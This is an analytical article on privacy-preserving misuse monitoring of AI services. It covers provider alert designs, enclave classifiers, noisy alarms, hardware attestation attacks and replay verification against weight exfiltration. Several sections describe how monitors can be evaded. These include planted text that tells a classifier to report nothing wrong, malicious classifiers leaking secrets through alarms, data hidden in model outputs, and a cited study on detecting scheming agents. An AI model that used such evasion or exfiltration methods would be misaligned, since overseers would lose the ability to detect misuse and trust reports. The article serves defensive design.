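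Anthropic announced its own version on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyse a "rolling window" of traffic, of unstated length, for signs of serious misuse. These include attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and evidence that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Customers choose separately whether to store the data themselves, whether to manage the encryption keys, and whether to have fully automated review.

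| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where conversations stay | With Anthropic or the cloud company that supplies the model | In the customer's cloud storage | In the customer's cloud storage, if it chooses |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, with an option for customer-managed keys | OpenAI and the customer, if the customer adds a key | The customer, if it chooses |
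| What automated checks read | All prompts and responses from the past 30 days | Each request as it arrives, then stored records of related ones | A rolling window of traffic |
| Who receives alerts | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
| Who reviews the content | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer |

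In all three designs, the provider's software has to read the text. In Anthropic's version, according to a Wells Fargo executive quoted by Help Net Security, the bank keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". The model also needs the prompt in readable form to answer it. Neither announcement mentions an enclave or attestation, so a customer has to trust the provider not to copy the text while processing it, whereas Apple's design tries to make that trust unnecessary.

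Anthropic's system was not yet ready in late 2026. *Covered Models*, in a version that includes Claude Fable 5.2 of 9 November, describes a phased rollout beginning in the autumn. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for internal business applications. OpenAI's system is further along. Its developer documentation already has rules for using the system and refers readers to an appendix of the technical white paper that the company had promised for September.

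### Exceptions that let content out

According to the same documentation, OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models in two ways, after written notice. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores encrypted conversations on its own servers but keeps them from human reviewers unless the law requires otherwise. Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI can keep conversations that its classifiers flag and have staff read them, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Safety Retention resembles Anthropic's June rule but applies only to selected customers and flagged content.

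Child sexual abuse material is a separate exception. US law requires AI providers to report apparent cases, so OpenAI scans images and files when customers upload them. If the classifier detects a possible match, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to examine, even under ZDR.

This exception can disclose far more than an ordinary alert because the reviewer receives the whole image. A one-megabyte photograph contains 8 million bits, which is more than a million six-bit alerts contain. For a children's hospital, the image classifier's false-positive rate could therefore matter more than the size of the alerts. A reviewer can at least look at a wrongly flagged image and dismiss it.

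### How many bits an alert carries

Suppose an alert has one of 16 categories and one of 4 severities. There are 64 combinations, so the category and severity together carry at most 6 bits. But the provider also learns when the alert arrived and which account it concerns. A time recorded to the second can take 86,400 values in a day, and if the provider has 100,000 business accounts, the alert could concern any of them.

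| What the provider receives | Possible values | Bits per alert | Alerts needed to leak a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category and severity | 64 | 6.0 | 22 |
| Category, severity and time | 5.5 million | 22.4 | 6 |
| Category, severity, time and account | 553 billion | 39.0 | 4 |

An intruder in one customer's systems might control the first three items, but not which account the alert comes from. Only someone who controlled the checks for every customer could use all 39 bits, and that person could probably read the prompts directly.

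The number of alerts matters more than the number of categories. Doubling the categories to 32 adds only one bit per alert. If the provider receives at most one alert per account in a daily batch, each account produces one of 64 possible alerts or none, which comes to 6.02 bits a day, or about 2,200 bits a year. If every request can produce its own alert, a customer with 10,000 requests a day can leak 60,000 bits a day through category and severity alone.

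Honest alerts are rare, so they reveal much less on average. If one account in 10,000 has an alert on a given day, the daily category and severity carry at most about 0.002 bits per account. An alert still reveals a lot about the customer whose account is flagged, because the provider learns, for example, that someone at a particular law firm seems to be working on a biological weapon.

An alert's precise time can reveal even more. Providers also collect account and usage data, which OpenAI treats separately from customer content. If these data include the time of each request, staff could match an alert to one request and perhaps to the employee who sent it. Rounding the alert's time to the day would prevent most such matches and shorten each alert by 16.4 bits.

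That rounding delays the alert. Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can retrieve data once an attacker has taken it, so a report the next morning may be useless. The software could block the account at once and report it in the next batch, but the customer might then complain to the provider before the alert arrives.

The account's identity is harder to leave out, because OpenAI needs it to suspend a customer. OpenAI could receive an anonymous token instead, as Apple might in Private Cloud Compute, but business customers have contracts and invoices, so their provider already knows who they are.

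### Acting on an alert without the conversation

Suppose 20 of the provider's 100,000 accounts are abusive. If the automated checks catch 90% of them and flag one honest account in 1,000, the provider receives 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. A reviewer who could read the conversations might quickly clear many of the honest customers. If the provider sees only a category and a severity, it can't tell a company testing its own network from an attacker probing someone else's. If it blocked every flagged account, about 85% of the blocked accounts would be honest.

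OpenAI lets customers investigate using the records in their own systems. A customer who wants to appeal can send OpenAI the relevant conversation. Honest customers have a good reason to do so and attackers don't, so a refusal is somewhat suspicious. However, a law firm may have to refuse because the conversation contains a client's privileged documents. The provider would then have to either trust the firm or punish it for meeting its legal duty of confidentiality.

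Sending alerts to the customer works best when the customer is the victim. Someone using a stolen access key may send requests that look ordinary individually, but the customer's security team is well placed to check whether its own engineer was the one sending requests at 3 a.m. The team can also read the full conversation without exposing it to another company.

The same arrangement is dangerous when the customer is the attacker. A front company would receive detailed alerts about its own misuse and could reword its requests until the alerts stopped. OpenAI would at least have seen the category and severity of the early attempts. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe an equivalent signal to Anthropic. For customers on the temporary ZDR arrangement, Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. That should stop some of this misuse, but attackers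 spread misuse over many requests to evade those classifiers. Vetting customers before they join probably offers more protection than the alerts do.

Separate storage also makes attacks across several customers harder to detect. If someone steals keys from 30 companies and uses each for one part of an attack, each security team sees only a fragment. OpenAI says it wants to detect coordination across accounts, but its post doesn't explain how the checks would combine different customers' records. Thirty alerts in the same category on the same day would be a clue, but only if each fragment was suspicious enough to cause an alert.

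A fixed list of categories also keeps the provider from discovering kinds of misuse that aren't on it. Clio could find a spam operation without anyone describing it in advance, because it released text about clusters of conversations. An alert in a category called "other" would show only that something odd had happened. The customer's staff might work out what happened, but they may have little reason to tell the provider, especially if doing so would embarrass their employer.

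The provider could receive more than six bits without receiving a full transcript. A conversation of 12,000 characters can contain 72,000 bits at 6 bits per character. Adding a code for one of 1,024 fixed explanations would take only 10 more bits, and the provider could learn from it whether, for example, the network under test belonged to the customer. This would help with false alarms and simple appeals, but not with new kinds of misuse, because someone has to write the explanations in advance.

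Customers also need some assurance that the alert stays small, because the provider writes the checking software and an update could add fields to the alert or send text. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, recommends encryption, confidential computing and attestation for such systems. He lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with appeals, incidents and where to draw the boundaries of trust. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, as of early September neither company had published an independent audit of its design or its specific criteria for judging a request unsafe. A stricter arrangement would require the customer's signature on any change to the monitoring program.

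### What retention costs customers

Customers told Anthropic that their main difficulty was adding another company to those that hold their data. They would have to notify all their customers, revise contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Many are also subject to laws on who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug safety reports. Their own reviewers have the training and clearance to read it, but Anthropic's don't.

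The EU's data protection rules, and the separate rules for health and financial records, also make it awkward for companies to approve data storage by a provider, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

Attackers can also steal stored conversations, and courts can demand them. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said this didn't affect ZDR customers because it had never had their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a court could demand logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the provider.

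These complaints come from companies that would gain from better terms. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, but Help Net Security points out that these were large buyers who selected themselves, so the consultation was not a survey of the market. Customers' actions are better evidence than their complaints. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under the June rule, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, refused to test the model because that would have exposed its secret questions. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that the policy would be unpopular and posed "real risks to our business success", but that it was essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

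Moving the records to the customer's storage avoids many of these drawbacks but adds others. Customers must pay for the storage, protect up to 30 days of sensitive conversations that ZDR would have deleted, and find staff to investigate the alerts. A large bank already has people who do this work, but a small software company may not, and the monitoring won't help if nobody reads the alerts. Employees may also prefer to have their conversations reviewed by a stranger at an AI company than by their own manager.

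Within weeks of calling retention essential, Anthropic agreed to let customers hold the data, and it gave eligible customers full ZDR in the meantime. This suggests that its staff never strictly needed to hold the records. Those eligible customers were using some of the most capable models available in November 2026 without the 30-day history that Anthropic had introduced to catch attacks spread over many requests. That risk may be reasonable with known companies that use the models only for internal work. It would be much harder to justify for an anonymous customer with a new account, whose past requests may be the only evidence of their intent.

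## A classifier in an enclave that releases one bit

In both OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs, the provider controls the program that reads the conversations, so it could widen the search without the customer knowing. To make a classifier look for a political affiliation instead of work on biological weapons, the provider only has to change the written description that the classifier works from. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes that the customer and the provider both sign that description, and that an enclave run only the description they signed.

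### How verifiably-scoped monitoring works

The provider keeps logs of the conversations but can't read them. *Auditor in a box*, a post that presents a prototype, describes the steps:

1. The customer and the provider sign a plan. It sets out which kinds of question the provider may ask, what form the answers take, and any minimum group size for statistics.
2. The enclave generates a pair of encryption keys. It publishes the key that encrypts, together with an attestation of the program it is running, and keeps the key that decrypts.
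3. The provider encrypts each conversation with the published key and stores only the encrypted copy.
4. To check for misuse, the provider sends the enclave the signed plan, the encrypted logs and its questions.
5. The enclave decrypts the logs, rejects any question outside the plan, and has an open-source language model answer the others.
6. A short, fixed program releases only the output that the plan allows, which can be a single yes or no.

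Each step in a plan is either code, which both parties sign word for word, or a call to a named open model with rules it must follow. Both parties must sign again if a step changes. Because ordinary code handles the release, the limit on the output holds even if the model misbehaves. The scope check is weaker, since a language model may have to judge whether a question fits the plan.

The limit is exactly one bit only if every run ends in a yes or a no. In the post's example plan, a final check can also withhold the result. With a yes-or-no answer, withholding is a third possible outcome, which raises the limit to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. To keep the limit at one bit, the program would have to send "no" whenever it crashes or would otherwise withhold the answer.

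The designers call the arrangement "ZDR-lite" because the logs still exist. It would let a provider look for misuse spread over weeks, which true zero data retention rules out. But as with OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs, the customer has to trust the provider not to keep the readable text after answering a prompt, unless the main model runs in an enclave too.

### The prototype and its appeals process

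The prototype runs example plans from start to finish on a real enclave server. In one, a user uploads a batch of chat messages, and the provider may ask only how many are about work and how many are personal. The program applies a minimum group size of three and releases the counts. This releases more than one bit, because with 1,000 messages the number about work could take up to 1,001 values, or 10 bits.

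The prototype isn't secure yet. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, a restart may erase the plans, and nobody with a motive to break the system has tried. So far the prototype is evidence that the parts work together. It includes a tool for comparing how often different prompts raise false alarms or miss real cases, but the post gives no detection rates for actual misuse, so there is little evidence of how much such a monitor would catch.

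The classifier has to be a model that both sides can examine, and open models are usually weaker than the best closed ones. *Training deliberative monitors for black box scheming* gives some idea of the gap. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, to spot AI agents that secretly work against their instructions. The trained model did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small closed models, but worse than larger, more expensive ones such as Claude Opus 4.6.

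A provider that receives one bit can't tell a mistaken alarm from a correct one, so the designers added appeals. The flagged customer has a set time to respond. They can correct the data, for instance by fixing a typing error that set off the classifier, and have the check run again. They can also propose another question whose answer would clear them, such as whether an apparent reference to a public figure is really the name of an internal product. The enclave evaluates the evidence, and the provider never sees it. This would suit a law firm that can't send a privileged document to OpenAI.

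The designers argue that evidence to clear a customer exists exactly when the alarm was wrong, so they can use an oversensitive classifier. This seems too optimistic, because a security engineer whose client approved a test over the phone may have nothing on file, while an attacker can forge a letter of approval. Attackers could also use appeals for practice, submitting small changes until one passes. To discourage this, the enclave records every appeal, including rejected ones, in a public ledger.

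The ledger can also leak information, because after each successful appeal a language model inside the enclave writes a few words of free text about what changed. A note as long as the post's example, "Corrected a misspelled name", could carry 162 bits, enough for a 128-bit key, no matter how strict the limit on the alarm is. A fixed list of reasons would avoid this.

### How one-bit answers add up

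*Auditor in a box* suggests that an outside auditor could receive one bit a week about an AI company's internal practices. That is at most 52 bits a year. At that rate, a malicious program would need about two and a half years to leak a 128-bit key, but only 20 weeks to single out one person among a million.

Even with an honest program, an overseer who chooses each question after seeing the last answer can search for a secret, as in Smith's example of comparisons. If one customer among 10,000 is preparing a merger, the provider can identify that customer with at most 14 yes-or-no questions by halving the list each time. A safety team could use the same search to find an offender, receiving at most 14 bits instead of the 10,000 needed for a separate alarm for every customer.

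Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, deals with this problem by rationing questions. In this design, a language model in an enclave inspects private data, such as a company's source code, and answers an outsider's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A hostile questioner could ask for a secret key one bit at a time. Rowstron suggests a limit of about 40 questions a session, which caps the leakage at

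40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits

After one session, a 256-bit key would still have 2¹⁷⁶ possible values, so it would be safe. But four sessions could release 320 bits, enough to reveal the whole key, so the owner of the data also has to limit the number of sessions. The answers to 40 good questions could also reveal a lot about how a rival company trains its models, even if they revealed nothing about the key.

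A tight limit on how much information can leave also hinders honest audits. Rowstron had the system audit its own source code and needed 39 small questions to answer five broad ones, such as whether the code implemented what the paper described.

The signed plan restricts which questions the provider can ask. If it fixes the wording of three yes-or-no questions, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, asking them a thousand times about the same logs reveals at most 3 bits. If the plan fixes only the topic, the provider can still search for a particular customer. "Has any customer whose name begins with A to M asked about growing a pathogen?" is on topic, but the answer also helps narrow down who asked. The safest plan would therefore fix the exact questions and the number of runs.

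The enclave also has to keep count of the queries it has answered. Under the ZDR-lite design, restarting the same program on the same chip recovers the decryption key. If the count existed only in the enclave's memory, the provider could reset it by restarting the server and then query the same logs again. Rowstron avoids this by having the data's owner sign a permission that works only with the copy of the program running at the time of signing.

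As with the hospital's alert, the time an answer arrives can carry information. Rowstron suggests sending every answer after the same delay but didn't build this.

### Adding noise to one alarm

Another way to limit an alarm is to make it unreliable on purpose, as Apple does with the answers to its polls. Suppose the enclave sends one bit a week about each customer, and the fixed output program reports the classifier's verdict with probability

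p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite verdict otherwise. This makes the alarm ε-private, and its capacity is

1 − p log₂(1/p) − (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

At ε = 3, the alarm is truthful 95.3% of the time and carries at most 1 − 0.067 − 0.209 ≈ 0.72 bits. At ε = 1, it is truthful 73.1% of the time and carries at most 0.16 bits.

This is the simplest case of a limit that *Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (Tiwari, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for an advertising system. The system's classifier runs in a web browser and guesses a visitor's job function and seniority, and the size and industry of their employer. Because the advertising company can replace the model every week, the system is designed so that nobody has to trust it. The browser gives the model no network access. A separate, small program that rarely changes adds noise to the model's guesses and releases them at most once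 a week on each site. The model can't skip the noise because it has no control over the output.

For a guess with K possible values, the capacity is log₂ K minus the entropy of the noise. At ε = 3 for each guess, the four capacities are 1.24, 1.34, 1.45 and 1.26 bits. They add up to about 5.3 bits per site per week, even if the model is malicious. A safety monitor could divide the work in the same way, with the fixed output program adding the noise.

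Noise that is tolerable in advertising can ruin a safety alarm, because offenders are rare. The table below assumes 10,000 customers, one offender, and a classifier that never makes a mistake.

| ε | Truthful alarms | Capacity per alarm | False alarms per week | Chance that a flagged customer is the offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.16 bits | 2,689 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.72 bits | 474 | 1 in 500 |
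| 9.2 | 99.99% | 0.9985 bits | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| No noise | 100% | 1 bit | 0 | Certain |

An alarm multiplies the odds that a customer is the offender by e^ε. Before the alarm, those odds are 1 to 9,999, so an alarm is right half the time only if e^ε is about 10,000, or ε is about 9.2. That setting also gives a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, but almost the whole bit gets through the noise. At ε = 3, the noise removes only 28% of the capacity, yet it produces 474 false alarms a week.

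The inequality that limits what aggregate reports can reveal about one user also limits the alarm, whatever kind of noise is added. With ε = 3 and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, any alarm catches the offender at most 0.2% of the time.

Innocent customers could clear themselves on appeal, but there would be hundreds of appeals a week. Appeals would also defeat the purpose of the noise, because the flagged customer who couldn't win one would probably be the offender.

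Waiting improves detection if each week's noise is independent. At ε = 3, an offender who stays active has an 86% chance of being flagged three weeks in a row, and only about one innocent customer will be flagged all three times. But three weeks use a total ε of 9, nearly the 9.2 needed for one good alarm.

Tiwari and colleagues prevent this kind of averaging by reusing the noise. Their program calculates the noise from a secret key and the true value, so on a given site the same value always produces the same output. A safety monitor that did this would flag the same 474 innocent customers every week. An offender whose alarm the noise suppressed would stay hidden as long as the classifier's verdict stayed the same.

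Reused noise also helps a malicious classifier. It could deliberately send "no" about a customer one week and "yes" the next, while its accomplice outside watches whether the output changes. At ε = 3 the output changes for 91% of customers, and every later alarm about those customers carries a full bit. With reused noise, the capacities in the table are therefore safe limits for one week but not for a long series. The same is true of the 5.3 bits in the advertising system.

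### Honest and malicious alarms

These capacities describe a malicious classifier that picks its verdicts to spell out a message. As with the providers' alerts, an honest classifier reveals much less on average. If it flags one customer in 10,000 and the output program adds no noise, the alarm carries

0.0001 × log₂ 10,000 + 0.9999 × log₂(1/0.9999) ≈ 0.0015 bits

per customer per week. Over a year that is at most 0.08 bits, compared with 52 bits in the worst case, although an alarm still reveals 13.3 bits about the customer it flags.

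The figure a customer should plan for depends on how much they trust the classifier. A cautious customer should assume the full bit because, although they can read the output program line by line, nobody can check a neural network by reading its weights.

A malicious model could also use a false alarm to leak information unrelated to misuse. A reader's comment on *Auditor in a box* gives the example of a model that accuses a company of breaking the law if, and only if, the company has started using a particular training technique. The company would win its appeal, but the bit would already have revealed that it uses the technique. The reader suggests using five models from firms in five countries and releasing only the majority's answer, so that three models would have to collude to raise a false alarm.

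### What the enclave itself can leak

The one-bit limit applies only to what the output program sends. A provider that also operates the server can observe how long each run takes and how the enclave uses memory. The party that the customer wants to restrict to one bit may therefore be the one best able to observe any other information that leaks.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of enclaves for AI agents, explains that language models generate text in a regular sequence of memory accesses, which another program on the same machine may be able to observe. Researchers have extracted keys from enclaves through similar side channels, but nobody has systematically studied what these channels reveal about a language model's work. Until someone does, we can't rule out that the total leakage is much larger than the official output of one bit per run.

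The attestation must also be genuine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) requires the hardware supplier to guarantee that the hardware's signing key hasn't leaked and that the hardware measures the loaded code correctly. Recent attacks have undermined the guarantee about the signing key on widely used server chips.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from a fully updated Intel server and forged attestation reports. They also passed NVIDIA's check for protected AI chips while running programs with no protection. The attack needs physical access, and Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope. That exclusion may be acceptable when a hospital rents a server from a cloud company it trusts, but it is much less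 acceptable when the enclave is meant to keep out the server's operator.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) describe a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with the company's current enclave technology. An operator with full control of the machine can forge a report for any firmware version, so a customer can't rely on a report that a Milan server has the latest security updates.

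A provider with a forged attestation report could run its own program in place of the agreed one and have the customer's logs encrypted to a key the provider holds. The signed plan, the limit on questions and the one-bit output would then give the customer no protection.

Genuine hardware isn't enough if the software around it has security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious, in the system Meta built for WhatsApp's AI features. In one case, the server loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its fingerprint of the code, so an insider at Meta could have added hostile code and still passed attestation. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 problems completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to the implementation rather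 than to the idea of enclaves, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

Attestation also describes a program only as it starts. Huang, Kao and colleagues (2026) point out that it therefore doesn't detect an attacker who later takes over the program by corrupting its memory. A monitoring program is exposed to this attack because it reads logs full of text that strangers wrote.

Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the largest problem is that outsiders can't audit the chips. They have to trust a few manufacturers to design the chips properly and guard the keys. Anyone who controls those keys could produce a valid report for any program without having the chip. Projects such as OpenTitan publish open designs for security chips, but manufacturing is still hard to inspect. A company may accept this risk more readily than a government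 that suspects the chip's maker of working for a rival. Inspectors may prefer methods that need no trusted processor.

If the enclave fails under ZDR-lite, the provider can read the stored logs. The customer is then roughly as exposed as under ordinary 30-day retention, if the logs cover the same period. Under true zero data retention, the provider would have had nothing to read. The design is therefore a small risk for a customer who would otherwise accept retention, and a larger one for a customer who already has full ZDR.

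Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype on Amazon's enclaves that cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary inference on a CPU and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics chip. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, and in *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) found that one added less than 1% to the response time of a large model with long inputs.

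### Fooling the classifier

An enclave can prove that the agreed model ran, but not that its answer was right. A user can plant text in a conversation that instructs the model to report that nothing is wrong. Because the model is open, the user can test this text on a private copy until it works.

*Auditor in a box* proposes approving several models and picking one at random for each run. If the planted text fools four models out of five, an attacker has an 11% chance of passing ten weekly checks, but text that fools all five passes every time. Each party could also add a secret filter in front of the model, since an attacker can't practise against a filter they have never seen. But the other party can't inspect that filter either, so the filter's output needs a strict limit as well.

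Rowstron relies on deterrence rather than trying to block planted text. Before an audit starts, the data's owner signs a fingerprint of every file. The owner and the enclave then both sign a running record of what the model reads, so an owner who plants instructions leaves signed evidence of it. The weakness is that the detailed record is encrypted with the owner's key, so an outsider who suspects cheating would need a contract or a court order to see it.

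Models also give inconsistent answers when nobody is attacking them. Rowstron tested the system on 21 published codebases, with an emulated enclave and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview running outside it. When the questioner had the wrong paper, the system always correctly answered that the code didn't implement it. But 18 of the 63 answers to three questions unrelated to the paper, such as whether the code was of production quality, changed between two runs.

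Whether a customer's security work looks suspicious is also a matter of judgement, and the provider can't tell from a single bit how close the decision was. Allowing "unsure" as a third answer would raise the limit on each run by a little over half a bit. The provider could then start with a second check when the model was unsure, and save suspensions for clearer cases.

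## Model outputs as a leak and how replay verification limits it

A confined AI service has to send answers to its users even if its oversight channel is narrow, and these answers are much longer than any alert. An intruder who controls the server running the model could hide data such as an encryption key, another customer's prompts or the model's weights in ordinary-looking answers, and an accomplice with a customer account could collect it. The overseer here is usually the model's owner, who needs to know whether the server is still sending what the model wrote.

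A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A choice among about 130,000 tokens can carry 17 bits, so a 500-token answer could in theory carry 8,500 bits, enough for 33 256-bit keys. An answer that used all this capacity would be gibberish, and a simple filter for improbable text would catch it. Fluent text carries less, but the sender still has many choices of wording.

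In replay verification, the owner runs the same prompt through the same model on a trusted machine and checks whether each token is the one the server should have sent.

### How a seed prescribes each token

At each position in an answer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The server then picks a token at random, favouring those with high logits. The random numbers come from a generator whose output depends entirely on a starting number called the seed. If the server must use a seed that the owner knows, the owner can work out which token the server should have picked.

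Many servers use a method called Gumbel-Max sampling, which gives each token i a total

z_i = l_i / T + g_i, where g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

Here l_i is the token's logit, T is the temperature setting, and u_i is the random number between 0 and 1 that the seed assigns to that token at that position. The server sends the token with the highest z_i. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it, because e^(−z_i) behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at an average rate of e^(l_i/T). The highest z_i corresponds to the shortest wait, and the chance that a particular event occurs first is its share of the total rate.

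Suppose the candidate tokens are "rest", "sleep" and "walk", with logits of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the seed adds noise of −0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, giving totals of 1.7, 2.8 and 0.7. The prescribed token is "sleep" because it has the highest total. If the server sent "rest", the verifier would find a gap of 1.1 between the two tokens' totals.

The verifier feeds the served answer into the model and calculates, for every position at once, which token should have followed the text so far. It doesn't write a new answer, because a single different token would change the text after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that models often process existing text three to five times as fast as they write new text. Replaying every answer would therefore take very roughly a fifth to a third of the computing used to write them.

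### Why honest machines disagree

A mismatch between the two machines doesn't by itself prove that something was wrong, because they may calculate slightly different logits. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if it adds from left to right, but to 101 if it adds the two small numbers first.

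The order changes because servers process requests in batches. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums, so the answer to a prompt can depend on how many other people are using the service. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this varying load as the main reason nearly all services give inconsistent answers (quoted in Willison, 2025).

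Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times without random sampling and produced 80 different answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave another Qwen model 1,319 maths problems under three different loads. The wording changed on 790 of them, and the final answer changed on 33.

These differences rarely change any given token. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched when the seed was the same, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Most mismatches occur at near-ties. For example, if "sleep" had a total of 2.800 and "rest" had 2.799, a rounding difference could reverse their order. An attacker could change a token at a near-tie and blame rounding, but that explanation isn't plausible when the gap is wide.

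### The fixed-seed score and the three-tier rule

A verification scheme published in November 2025 turns this into a rule. It gives each token a score for how easily rounding could have led an honest server to send it. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, write this fixed-seed score as

score = ln Φ( −Δ / (σ√2) )

Here Δ is the gap between the prescribed token's total and that of the token the server sent, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ is the assumed size of the numerical noise. If the server sent the prescribed token, Δ is zero and the score is ln ½ ≈ −0.69. With σ = 1, the score drops below −5 when the gap exceeds about 3.5.

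The scheme then sorts tokens into three tiers:

- A token is safe if its score is at least −5.
- A token with a lower score is suspicious if it is still among the model's eight or so likeliest choices before the random noise.
- A token with a lower score is dangerous if it is further down the model's ranking.

The tiers also limit how much information each token could have carried. A safe token can carry at most log₂ of the number of tokens the verifier would have accepted at that position, which is zero bits if it would have accepted only one. A suspicious token counts as 3 bits because it could have been any of about eight tokens, and a dangerous token counts as the full 17 bits.

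Karvonen and colleagues use a similar comparison to check that an AI provider is running the model it advertises. Their method detected a compressed version of a model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. They also mention a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. An owner might therefore find replay useful even if nobody tries to steal the weights.

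### What the theorems bound and assume

The scheme's designers prove three limits on what an attacker can send without being flagged. The first allows the accomplice to know the seed. Suppose the verifier accepts an answer of ℓ tokens only if an honest server would have sent it with probability at least 2^(−ℓb), where b is an allowance in bits per token. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so at most 2^(ℓb) answers can pass, and a choice among them carries at most ℓb bits. For a random secret of n bits, the accomplice's chance of recovering it beats a blind guess by at most

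(2^(ℓb) − 1) / 2ⁿ

With b = 0.1 bits per token, a 500-token answer can carry 50 bits, and the chance of recovering a 128-bit key from it is at most about 1 in 2⁷⁸. The theorem also gives an upper limit on the false-positive rate, but that limit exceeds 100% unless b is at least 17 bits, so the rate has to be measured in experiments.

The other two theorems assume that the accomplice doesn't know the seed. They treat a randomly chosen share p of positions as having q acceptable tokens and the rest as having only one. The designers' experiments suggest that p is about 2% and q is 2. If the attacker can try only a limited number of continuations, the leak can't be much more than p log₂ q = 0.02 bits per token.

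The third theorem also requires the attacker to commit to each token before learning the random numbers for the next one. Its published formula gives a limit of 0.86 bits per token for the same values of p and q, which is far weaker than a limit of 0.02. A token outside the attacker's control is right for the accomplice half the time by chance, but the formula treats it as always wrong. Correcting this lowers the limit to about 0.0003 bits per token.

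Attackers may be able to do better than the last two limits suggest, because they can choose prompts that produce more near-ties than usual. The theorems also rely on several conditions:

- The verifier works honestly and leaks little itself, and it has an accurate log of every prompt, answer and seed.
- The attacker can't predict which answers the verifier will replay.
- The attacker can't choose the seed or keep retrying until a convenient one comes up.
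- Nothing leaks through timing or other side channels.

The log is awkward for customers with zero data retention, because the verifier would have to replay each answer before the provider discarded it. The verifier reads everything, but it only has to report whether there is an alarm, which takes one bit per report, or 365 bits a year at one report a day.

A cryptographic proof that the server ran the model correctly would remove the need to trust a verifier, but it is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a small model, or 15 days for a 500-token answer.

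### The limit of half a per cent

The designers tested the scheme on four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, using up to 500 tokens per answer. The designers counted the bits that the three tiers would have allowed at each position, rather than trying particular attacks.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models, the limit was less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, so stealing a given amount of data would take over 200 times as long. The maximum is 17 bits per token, which puts the limit at less than 0.085 bits per token. A 500-token answer could carry about 42 bits instead of 8,500. Longer prompts, of up to 12,000 tokens, weakened the limit only slightly.

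The factor of 200 compares the scheme with an attacker who sends gibberish. A fairer comparison is with an attacker who has to write fluent text, because the text's unpredictability limits how many bits it can hide. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how far chatbot conversations could be compressed without loss. A general language model reduced them to 18% of the maximum size, and models adapted to each topic reduced them to 9%. At a maximum of 17 bits per token, that is about 3 and 1.5 bits per token. A limit of 0.085 bits per token therefore slows an attacker who writes fluent text by a factor of roughly 18 to 36.

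The scheme's false-positive rate was about 0.01%, so it wrongly labelled about one honest token in 10,000 as dangerous. At that rate, an honest answer of 500 tokens has a 5% chance of containing at least one mislabelled token, and 250 such answers would contain about 12 on average. An owner who raised the alarm at every token labelled dangerous would therefore get frequent false alarms.

### Adding up weak evidence

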